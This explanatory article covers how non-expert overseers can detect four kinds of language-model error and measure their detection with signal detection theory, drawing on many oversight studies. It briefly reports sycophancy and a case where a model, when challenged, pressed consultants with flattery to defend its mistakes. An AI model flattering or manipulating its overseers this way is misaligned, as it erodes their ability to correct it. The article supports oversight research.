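# Teaching non-expert overseers to recognize distinct kinds of model error

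## The overseer's decision and what training could change

Human oversight of AI means having a person monitor an AI system's output and step in when it is wrong. For example, a new caseworker in an American food-assistance office might ask the office chatbot whether a student with two part-time jobs qualifies for benefits. The chatbot replies that he does, gives the income limit and cites a paragraph of the state manual. The caseworker must then approve, correct or reject the answer, though she could not reliably have worked it out herself. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of queues in the American food-assistance programme, cites a randomized trial in which accurate chatbots helped caseworkers with factual questions. When a chatbot is inaccurate, the caseworker may not notice, because a wrong answer can look much like a right one.

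The caseworker is a non-expert overseer because she has authority over the model's output but lacks the knowledge to produce the right answer alone. The law is creating more such roles. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Training is an obvious remedy, though *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes its benefits for overseers as inconsistent.

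Part of the trouble may be that "error" covers several different things. The manual paragraph the chatbot cites may not exist (fabrication). The income limit may be last year's (outdated knowledge). The paragraph may be real but have nothing to do with students (misattribution). Or the chatbot may have the right limit and both wages and still reach the wrong conclusion (a reasoning slip). Each kind of error calls for a different check, so people might oversee better if they could tell them apart.

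### Four outcomes

An output is either right or wrong, and the overseer either accepts it or overrides it by rejecting or changing it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Output is wrong | Output is right |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer overrides | Catch | False alarm |
| Overseer accepts | Miss | Correct acceptance |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she flags as wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, so it grows as the catch rate falls. Underreliance means overriding correct outputs, and it grows with the false-alarm rate. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on when people rely on machines, uses the older terms misuse and disuse and gives examples of each. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated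 navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Neither rate means much alone. A caseworker who rejects every answer catches every error but gets no benefit from the chatbot. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, points out that a record of only accept-or-reject decisions cannot distinguish real review from rubber-stamping. Filling in the table requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and often nobody knows that in daily work.

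Overreliance describes what happened, and automation bias is one explanation for it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to human-factors research in aviation. If the caseworker has the current manual open beside her and approves the old limit anyway, automation bias is a fair diagnosis. If she has no manual, she has still overrelied on the chatbot, but she had no contrary evidence to ignore.

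*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. The caseworker makes an error of omission if the chatbot leaves out a deduction that the student could claim and she does not think of it either. Omissions are hard to place in the table above because every sentence in the reply may be true. One likely mechanism is reduced effort. Skitka and colleagues, whom *Black Box Warning* quotes in a discussion of chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information.

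Expertise does not remove the tendency; radiologists show it too. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in naive and expert users alike and concluded that training alone does not prevent the resulting errors. That leaves open how far training might reduce them. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI-literacy training, reasoned less accurately when a model's suggestions contained deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it also leaves open how much the training helped, if at all.

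### Better judgement or more suspicion

Suppose the caseworker takes a course and her catch rate goes up. She may have become better at telling wrong answers from right ones, or she may have become more suspicious of all answers. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures these two changes separately.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a framework for oversight. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, by which they mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They distinguish a person's sensitivity (how well she detects errors) from her response bias (how readily she reports one, given the evidence she perceives), and they sort the influences on both into features of the task, the system and the person. Training aims to change the person,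 so it may fail if the problem lies in the task or the system.

The picture behind the theory is simple enough. Every output leaves the overseer with some impression of wrongness, from an odd figure, say, or a vague citation. Wrong outputs tend to leave a stronger impression than right ones, but the two groups overlap, so she has to draw a line somewhere and override whatever falls beyond it. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups, in standard deviations. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, a person with a d′ of zero cannot tell the groups apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the line. Both come from the two rates:

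d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, below which that proportion of the area lies. A proportion of one half gives zero, larger proportions give positive numbers, and smaller ones give negative numbers. An overseer who flags more of everything raises both rates, which lowers c, so a lower c means more suspicion. When c is zero, she misses wrong outputs at the same rate as she raises false alarms on right ones. At a rate of exactly 0 or 1, z becomes infinite, which happens often in short tests. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies these formulas to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. To avoid infinite values, it adds one half to the count of catches or false alarms and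 one to the number of items before dividing.

How suspicious should an overseer be? The same work gives the rule that maximizes expected value, as a threshold β*. It is the number of times likelier her evidence must be under a wrong output than under a right one before she should override:

β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]

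An overseer's threshold for rejecting an output should be higher when errors are rare or false alarms are especially harmful, and lower when missed errors are. So a course that only makes people warier could improve decisions in an office that accepts every output but worsen them in one that already rejects too many. Training that raises d′, the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, would help in both offices.

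Accuracy scores can hide the difference between a change in sensitivity and a change in criterion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models act as overseers and judge recommendations that came with more or less elaborate accounts of how the recommender had reached them. The overseers caught nearly every error throughout, but the most susceptible one's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew longer. Because the overseers were language models, the result illustrates the arithmetic more than it predicts what people do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), which reviews how users deal with wrong answers, describes an experiment in which Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from a language model on reasoning and estimation problems. The advice came with a standing disclaimer,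 with uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that only implied the answer. Each measure reduced overreliance in some conditions, but none reliably made people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad. This is the pattern to expect when the criterion changes but sensitivity does not.

An overseer's d′ can change. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, say it depends on whether the relevant cues are available, whether the overseer notices them, and whether she interprets them correctly. Training can improve noticing and interpreting, but it can't make up for an office's lack of a current manual. A single d′ also averages over the four kinds of error, and a person may be good at spotting invented paragraphs but very bad at spotting wrong arithmetic. Separate catch rates for each kind would show that difference. The false-alarm rate can't be split in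 the same way, because a correct output belongs to no kind of error.

### Trust that matches the average, and trust that follows the case

Researchers on automation describe much the same problem in terms of trust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour that depends on other things besides trust, so the caseworker may distrust the chatbot and still use it because forty people are waiting. In Lee and See's account, trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust and can lead to misuse, while trust below it is distrust and can lead to disuse.

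Trust that matches the system's average reliability is not enough, and Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability; it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A caseworker whose trust has high functional specificity believes the chatbot about where to find a form but doubts it about income limits. With high temporal specificity, she doubts it more in the weeks after the limits change. For an overseer, the useful sense of "calibrated trust" is this stricter one, in which trust rises and falls with the system's reliability in the case at hand.

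Matching trust to a chatbot's average reliability is different from telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which d′ measures. A caseworker could know exactly how often the chatbot errs and override that share of its answers at random. Her trust would match its average reliability perfectly, but her catch rate would equal her false-alarm rate, so her d′ would be zero.

Experience does not reliably produce even the average match. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants learned after each conversation whether their answer was correct, they followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the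 always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, and Jones and colleagues found no real difference in persuasiveness between the two. The task was also easier than the caseworker's, because participants with an always-wrong assistant had only one fact to learn about it, whereas the caseworker's chatbot is right about some things and wrong about others.

General wariness of AI is an uncertain substitute for recognizing distinct kinds of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that people skeptical of AI detected its errors more reliably than people who favoured automation. An older experiment that Lee and See report suggests the opposite. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. The tasks and scales differ,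 and attitude may affect error detection differently when people review text than when they watch a machine.

Much of this literature measures behaviour, so a result about "trust" is often a result about whether users accepted the AI's output. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as distinct ideas but measure both in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI.

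### Five steps from a wrong answer to a better one

An overseer takes several steps to correct a wrong output, and a course might help with any of them. The caseworker's steps are as follows.

1. Suspect: she doubts the answer, perhaps because the income limit looks low.
2. Name the kind of error: she guesses that the figure is out of date, and that the paragraph itself is probably real.
3. Check: she looks up the current limit.
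4. Override: she rejects the chatbot's figure, although the reply is fluent and the queue is long.
5. Replace: she enters the right limit, works out the case again or passes it to a supervisor.

This sequence builds on a distinction that Blanchard and colleagues draw between skepticism, verification and reliance. Within verification, they also distinguish attempting a check from finding the error. People can also reject an answer without checking it, or use an answer they doubt. Of the steps, naming has the least evidence. The nearest idea in their review is suspicion that comes from knowing that certain content, such as numbers or citations, is prone to error, but none of the studies they reviewed compared categories of content. These categories are also not kinds of error, since a citation can be invented, outdated or misattributed.

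An intervention can succeed at one step and fail at the next. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a message, given in advance, that aimed to lower people's trust in AI-generated information. According to Blanchard and colleagues' review, the message lowered general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims on people's reasoning. In another trial in the same review, medical students received the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and their use of its diagnostic advice did not change. That trial recorded only whether students took the advice, so it is unclear whether the warning failed to raise doubt or the doubt failed to change their decisions, and each problem would call for different training.

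Warnings sometimes work. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people adopted less of an AI system's bias when they were warned.

Beck and colleagues found that people accept more mistakes when correcting them takes more effort. An overseer might spot, identify and confirm an error but still accept it because rejecting it would mean writing something better. This affects non-experts most, since they often cannot supply the right answer. A good replacement may be "I don't know", or a referral to someone who does, but AI advice seems to discourage people from admitting they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments with six hard questions about films, chosen because they tended to draw fabricated answers from the model. Participants could decline to answer at any point, but those with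 access to the model were less willing to do so, even when its advice was wrong and accuracy earned a reward.

Two questions about training remain. The first is whether non-experts can learn to tell fabrication, outdated knowledge, misattribution and reasoning slips apart. The second is whether their override decisions improve, so that they catch more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. Either could happen without the other. A trainee might label every error in an exercise correctly, then approve the same errors at work the following week. A colleague who has learned only that the chatbot is often wrong about income limits might override it well without being able to name the type of error.

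## Four kinds of error and how to check for each

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word based on the words before it. This process produces true and false sentences in the same fluent style, so fabrication, outdated knowledge, misattribution and reasoning slips can look much alike.

In all four cases, the model answered when it could have declined. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because their training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. On an exam that gives no marks for a blank and deducts none for a mistake, a guess can only raise the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on the same test of facts. One declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong. The other declined 1% and got 75% wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly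 higher, at 24% against 22%. Different scoring might discourage guessing, but some errors would remain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of wrong answers across all possible inputs.

Suppose the food-assistance caseworker receives the reply below. The reply is an invention, and so are the manual and the figures.

> Yes, he qualifies. A student must work at least 20 hours a week (manual, paragraph 412.7). He works 12 hours at a café and 7 at the campus library, so he meets the rule. His library wages do not count as income (paragraph 305). His café wages of $900 a month are below the limit of $1,580.

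This short answer contains all four kinds of error. The caseworker can find them by checking, in order, whether the cited source exists, whether it says what the answer claims, whether it is still current, and whether the conclusion follows. This order is based on logic rather than an experiment. The caseworker has to find a paragraph before checking what it says, and there is little point in checking whether a rule is current before confirming that the source states it.

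### Does the cited thing exist?

The caseworker opens the manual and finds that chapter 412 ends at paragraph 412.5. Paragraph 412.7 is a fabrication.

References are easy to fabricate because they have a fixed form. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model combines real author names, plausible titles and prestigious venues into a reference that looks authentic. The risk is greater on obscure subjects, where the training text contained little information. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds that a later stage of training, in which the model learns from sample questions and answers, can increase the risk because the usual method requires an answer every time and doesn't let the model express uncertainty.

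*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models and traced some of their errors, including invented names, back to training text. When models wrote programs that relied on software packages missing from the official index, 38% to 72% of the missing names, depending on the model, appeared in collections of training text. Some were files private to one person's project, and others were packages that their makers had since retired. A loose web search may therefore seem to confirm such a name, so the official index is a better check.

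A fabricated source seldom looks odd. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined non-existent references in scientific papers. Where the listed authors were real people, they had 68.8% more publications than those listed on comparable real references, so a prolific author's name doesn't show that a reference is real. Small details sometimes reveal the fabrication. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged a system's answers about their own papers. The system cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables.

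An overseer can check a reference by finding the source itself, whether that is the paragraph in the manual, the article on the journal's site, or the case in the court's records. Skipping this check can have legal consequences. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, cite *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York attorney was sanctioned for a brief containing case citations that ChatGPT had fabricated.

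Looking up one title is quick, but checking many takes a long time. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references in published papers, and a team of 16 needed about a month to review them by hand. Only 739 were definitely invalid, so a failed search is weak evidence of fabrication. A misspelled title or a gap in the database can also make a search fail.

Dead links raise the same problem. Rao and colleagues looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy. For OpenAI's research agent, about two thirds of the dead links had archived copies, which showed that the pages had once existed. An overseer who called every dead link from that agent a fabrication would usually have been wrong. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's search-assisted models had an archived copy, so calling them all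 fabrications would have been right. The archive is incomplete, so this method can mistake a real page for an invented one.

A successful search can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that nobody wrote, listed only because other papers cite them. A listing no longer proves that a work exists, so the overseer has to open the work itself.

### Does it say this?

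Paragraph 305 of the manual exists. It explains how to record wages from campus jobs and does not exempt them from anything, so the chatbot's claim is a misattribution.

A model can misreport a source even when it has been given the text. One cause is that it can lose track of which source said what. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a system that kept matching papers with the wrong years when it compared three of them. In another answer it referred to "a central theme in all three papers" when it had four, and drew on content that only the fourth contained. Another cause is misreading. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 statements, from summaries by the better models in their test, that the original articles did not support. In 83% the model had misreported something in the article, often by putting in the wrong person or action. In the other 17% it had added something from outside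 the article.

The user's request can also cause the error. Ravichander and colleagues asked models for references supporting false claims, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus. A model that complies must either invent a source or credit the claim to a real source that doesn't support it. A caseworker who asks "which paragraph says campus wages don't count?" makes the same kind of request if no paragraph does.

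Misattribution is harder to notice than fabrication because the link works and the title is on the subject. Zhao and colleagues consider real references that do not support the claim more common than invented ones and harder to detect.

The overseer has to find the passage and read the text around it, since the next sentence may state an exception. Searching for a distinctive number or term makes the passage faster to find. Checking a paragraph of a manual takes a couple of minutes, but checking a technical report may take an afternoon, and a non-expert may still be unsure whether the report supports the claim. If she can't find the passage, she should call the claim unconfirmed rather than misattributed, because in a long document she may have searched for the wrong word. Even a successful check shows only that the source makes the claim, and the source may be wrong or out of date.

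### Is it still current?

The limit of $1,580 was correct last year, but it has been $1,620 since October. If the reply had cited last year's table, the first two checks would have confirmed the figure, because the table exists and lists $1,580.

Huang and colleagues explain that a model's knowledge from training stops at a cutoff date and does not update afterwards, so when asked about something later, the model may repeat an answer that used to be right. Web search reduces the problem but can also return old pages. Some systems give links that were once real but are now dead, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a sign that these systems search a partly outdated index.

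An outdated statement may be the hardest of the four errors to suspect when reading, because it is specific and may match what the overseer remembers. The best warning sign is that the fact is of a kind that changes, such as an income limit, a price, an office-holder, a law or a software version. If a reply gives one of these without a date, it is worth checking.

To check for outdated information, an overseer finds the newest version from whoever issues it. This is easy when one body publishes a dated list, as with benefit limits, but hard when changes are scattered, as when a later court ruling weakens an earlier one without naming it. The newest version can also be the wrong one, because the overseer needs the version in force on the date that matters. If the student's claim concerns last August, last year's limit applies.

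### Does the conclusion follow?

Twelve hours and seven hours make 19, and the rule requires 20. The error is a reasoning slip, because the hours and the rule are correct but the conclusion is wrong.

It is also the only one of the four errors that changes the outcome. The 20-hour rule exists, although it is in paragraph 408.2. The student earns $480 a month from the library, so his income is $1,380, below both the old limit and the new one. A caseworker who corrected only the first three errors would have wrongly approved the application.

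A model can have every fact it needs and still fail to connect them. Huang and colleagues mention questions that require linking several facts, and the "reversal curse", in which a model correctly answers questions that follow a fact's original order, "A is B", but fails when asked to go from B to A. An early mistake can also lead to later ones, since each new word depends on the words already written. The survey illustrates the error with a model that solves 2x + 3 = 11 as x = 3, but the accompanying text wrongly gives the model's mistake as x = 4, which is the correct answer.

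Reasoning errors tend to occur at words like "so" and "which means". A fact-checker who takes each sentence separately can confirm every fact and still miss a conclusion that doesn't follow. An overseer can check the reasoning by redoing the step or by asking whether the conclusion could be false even if everything before it were true. Checking arithmetic takes seconds and requires no other document, so an overseer in a hurry could start there. Checking reasoning is much harder in specialized fields. A non-expert can add up hours but may be unable to judge whether a blood test rules out a disease. Sound reasoning from a wrong premise can also give a wrong answer, so this check comes last in a full review.

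### Cases on the border

Some real errors do not fit the definitions neatly, so anyone writing a training exercise has to decide in advance how to score them.

The 20-hour rule is true, but its source is invented. This counts as a fabrication under the definition because the cited paragraph does not exist. The caseworker should keep the rule and replace the reference. An invented source removes a reason to believe a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

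Other fabrications concern events after the training cutoff. Huang and colleagues describe a model that was asked who would be the Democratic candidate in the 2024 American presidential election and replied that Michelle Obama had announced her candidacy and was leading in the polls. The cause was a lack of recent knowledge, but the statement had never been true, so it is a fabrication. A trainee who labels it "outdated" has identified the cause instead of the kind of error, but this does little harm in practice, since a search for recent news exposes the error either way.

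False quotations, which credit a real person with words they never said, are harder to classify. They aren't outdated knowledge or slips, so they must be either fabrication or misattribution. Misattribution fits better because it covers quotations credited to a real source that does not contain them. If the reply also cites an interview that never took place, the interview is a fabrication. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions several confabulated or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, and a reporter who lost his job over quotations that an AI system had made up. The overseer can search for the exact words, but much of what people say never reaches the web. It helps to ask where and when the person said them, and sometimes only that person can confirm whether they did.

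A reference may also be partly real. The system that Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied often cited a real paper with the wrong journal, the wrong authors or an invented identification number. A librarian would find the paper by its title and might reasonably correct the details without rejecting the claim. Zhao and colleagues count only references whose titles do not exist, so their count misses most of these partly real ones.

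### What the four kinds leave out

The biggest omission is the ordinary false statement about a real thing, with no source attached. Huang and colleagues call this type "factual contradiction", consider it the most frequent, and give the example "Thomas Edison invented the telephone". Edison and the telephone both existed, the statement was never true, it cites nobody, and it contains no faulty inference. Factual contradictions were also the most frequent type in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of answers that one mid-sized Arabic model gave to factual questions, where they made up 58.9% of the errors that the annotators marked.

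The overseer can still catch such statements with the four questions if she widens the second one to ask, when a claim has no source, whether it appears in any reliable source. Trainees who learned only the four names, and not the questions, would have no label for what may be the most common error they meet.

Neither the names nor the questions help an overseer find omissions. Axios reports a Yale study in which AI-written drafts of clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe an answer about the limits of a modelling method that discussed computing requirements but never mentioned the exponential growth in combinations that caused them, which was the paper's central point. One of their scientists worried that people who had not read a paper closely would never notice such a gap. A caseworker can partly guard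 against omissions by listing what a complete answer needs before she reads the reply.

Some replies answer a different question from the one asked. A scientist asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, a kind of light-bending component, and received a mostly true account of their properties and uses. An overseer who remembers to compare the reply with the question can spot this error in seconds.

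Sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, is more a cause of errors than a kind of error. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and Huang and colleagues cite research in which both the raters and the software that learns from them showed a bias towards agreeable answers over truthful ones. A model that goes along with a caseworker's mistaken belief might produce a fabrication, a misattribution or a slip. Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" is a poor check because it may change its answer in response to the doubt in the question, or it may defend a mistake. Axios describes a Harvard study in which business consultants challenged a model's mistakes and it tried harder to persuade them, including through flattery.

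### Which classification could a layperson use?

Researchers have sorted model errors in several other ways. Two of the schemes concern causes, which an overseer usually cannot see.

Huang and colleagues sort causes of error by whether they arise in the training data, during training, or when the model generates its answer. An error may come from a rumour in the data, from training that discouraged "I don't know", or from the randomness that developers add to make the writing less dull. This sorting helps developers because each stage has its own remedies, but the caseworker sees only the finished text.

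Ravichander and colleagues sort errors by their relation to the training data. In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the data and the model still got it wrong. In a Type B error, the data contained a false statement, or a true one that misleads out of context. An error can be both Type A and Type B. In a Type C error, the data contained neither the correct fact nor such a statement, and the model over-generalized. Their results show that errors that look alike can have different origins. When models named the wrong college for an American senator, the right one was often in the data (Type A). When they described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the data gave the story little support. A layperson could not apply this scheme, because it requires searching the training data, which most developers keep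 private. Only one of the eight models in the software-package analysis had public data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched likely substitutes for the rest.

Huang and colleagues classify errors differently, separating errors of factuality, which conflict with the world, from errors of faithfulness, which conflict with the user's instructions, a text the user supplied or the rest of the answer. A layperson who has the instructions and the text can check faithfulness by comparing them with the reply. Reasoning slips correspond to what Huang and colleagues call logical inconsistency, and misattribution corresponds to context inconsistency when the source is a supplied document. They treat outdated knowledge as a cause of error, not a type. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists outdated training data among the causes.

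Martin-Boyle and colleagues' scheme starts from what a reader notices. Three scientists, a developer and a specialist in human-computer interaction built it from 68 questions and answers, and ten more scientists then tried it on answers about their own papers. It groups 20 error patterns into seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures. A layperson could use some patterns immediately, such as invented page numbers, self-contradiction and missing references. Others, such as "missed main point", require knowing the paper. The researchers left system failures off the scientists' checklist because recognizing them requires knowledge of how language models work.

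Even experts needed the checklist to notice some kinds of error. Only one of the ten scientists noticed invented citation details unprompted, but at least five found some when they used the checklist to look for them. The system ran on Mixtral, a small, older model, so the error categories probably carry over to current systems better than their frequencies do.

The one advantage of the four kinds over these schemes for a non-expert is that each leads directly to a check she can do. They cover less than the scientists' schema, and the border cases show that the names are less clear-cut than the checks.

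### What search and retrieval change

Many chatbots now use retrieval, which means they search the web or a set of documents before they answer. The passages they find are added to the model's input along with the question. This helps with recent and obscure facts, where a model without search is most likely to invent something or repeat outdated information. However, it also creates more opportunities for the model to misreport what a real source says.

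Models that search the web still invent links. Rao and colleagues tested links from research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, and from models that do a single round of searching. They classed 10.7% of the agents' links as invented, against 4.8% for the other models. The agents' figure depends heavily on Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of their links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the single-round models. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's agent may keep more closely to pages it has visited, but they could not inspect it to check.

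Automatic checking removes most dead links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them revise their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. Because it tests only whether a page exists, a checked reply may contain as many misattributions as before, so overseers should shift their effort from checking whether pages exist to checking whether they support the claims attributed to them.

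A system that should answer only from supplied documents may add outside information or overlook what the documents say. The one that Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested was told to use only the scientists' papers, but it drew on its general training when the papers lacked an answer. When asked what microphone array design a paper described, it replied that the context did not explicitly state this, although the paper's purpose was to explain that design. A claim that a document doesn't contain an answer therefore needs the same check as any other claim.

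### How often each kind occurs

Fabrication is the best-measured kind of error because software can test whether something exists. The rates below are shares of different things, so they can't be compared directly.

| What the researchers counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent references among all references in papers (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.21% to 1.91%, depending on the archive | August 2025 |
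| Papers at AI and security conferences with an invalid reference (Xu and colleagues) | 1.61%, up from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 | 2025 |
| Invented references among those that 13 models wrote on request (Xu and colleagues) | 14% to 95%, depending on the model | Published 2026 |
| Invented links from research agents (Rao and colleagues) | 10.7% | 2025 models |
| Fabrications among all marked errors (*HalluTruthQA-4K*) | 11.1% | August 2026 |
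| Conflicts with context among all marked errors (*HalluTruthQA-4K*) | 27.4% | August 2026 |
| Logical errors among all marked errors (*HalluTruthQA-4K*) | 1.1% | August 2026 |

False references are much rarer in published papers than among the references models write on request, partly because people still write most references themselves and remove some of the false ones. Zhao and colleagues still estimate that four archives of scientific papers had 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 alone. They examined 111 million references in those archives. Some real references always fail to match a database, so they used the failure rate from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess. The rate was highest in SSRN, an archive for social science and law.

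Most of the affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones, so an overseer who checks only a sample may miss them. If two of forty references are invented and she checks five at random, she will miss both about three times in four.

The low share of logical errors in *HalluTruthQA-4K* may be due more to the questions, which asked for facts, than to the model. A model has more chances to make such errors when it calculates a benefit or interprets a contract. In older tests by Ravichander and colleagues, GPT-4 got 86% of a set of yes-or-no problems wrong, including whether certain numbers were prime. That figure is now out of date, as are the other rates for models of its generation. The table has no row for outdated knowledge, which broad categories such as "factual contradiction" tend to include.

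Newer models have lower overall error rates, but the rate depends on whether claims or responses are counted. According to Aigazine, OpenAI found that 0.8% of the claims made by GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. A response makes many claims, so a caseworker who approves whole replies will meet errors in more than 0.8% of them. GPT-5.2, too, has since had successors.

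Some newer models also decline more often. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports that on a deliberately hard set of questions in 12 languages, the model answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time and gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time. In a separate test, it rejected false assumptions in users' questions 80% of the time. Neither result is broken down by the four kinds of error. If models do decline more often when they lack the facts, fabrication should become rarer. Misread sources and faulty steps, which can occur even when the facts are at hand, would then make up more of the errors the overseer has to catch.

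## What untrained overseers catch, and whether they agree on the kind of error

Untrained people already catch some AI errors, so a course is worth giving only if it improves on that. Several experiments measure this baseline by planting errors in a model's answers and recording how people react. None reports separate catch rates for fabrication, outdated knowledge, misattribution and reasoning slips. The largest experiments mostly used ordinary false statements with no source attached.

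### What a one-line warning changes

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 American adults 18 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model. Six answers were genuine. For the other twelve, the researchers had told the model to include a falsehood, which was subtle in six (a "minor hallucination") and blatant in six (a "major hallucination"). For example, the genuine answer about Napoleon's height was 5 feet 6.5 inches, the subtle falsehood 5 feet 4 and the blatant one 7 feet 2. About half the participants saw a notice with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. All participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with 3 for "unsure".

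| Answer | Mean rating, no warning | Mean rating, warning | Rated inaccurate, no warning | Rated inaccurate, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| Subtle falsehood | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Blatant falsehood | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The last two columns show the share of answers rated 1 or 2, which is the false-alarm rate for genuine answers and the catch rate for false ones. Without the warning, participants caught about a quarter of the subtle falsehoods and half of the blatant ones, and they flagged fewer than 9% of the genuine answers. They could tell true from false to some extent but were very reluctant to call anything wrong. Nahar and colleagues describe the catch rates as near or below chance, because someone clicking at random would choose 1 or 2 on 40% of the answers. However, random clicking would also flag 40% of the genuine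 answers, far more than participants did.

The warning improved their discrimination a little, since catches rose and false alarms didn't. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 0.70 to 0.93 for subtle falsehoods and from 1.32 to 1.59 for blatant ones, while the criterion c fell by less than 0.1 in both cases. It is reasonable to count "unsure" ratings as flags too, because an unsure overseer might well go and check. The gain in d′ then shrinks by about half, to 0.10 for subtle falsehoods and 0.13 for blatant ones, because part of the warning's effect was to change "unsure" ratings into rejections.

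Such a notice is unlikely to help a caseworker much. Warned participants still rated 46% of the subtle falsehoods as accurate, and they liked and shared false answers about as often as unwarned participants did. Two thirds of the answers in the experiment were false, a far higher share than most overseers see, and people who seldom see errors may look less hard for them.

### What search results add

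Search results, unlike a warning, give people new information about the answer in front of them. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 560 people and three newer models. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to search for themselves and upload a screenshot of the search.

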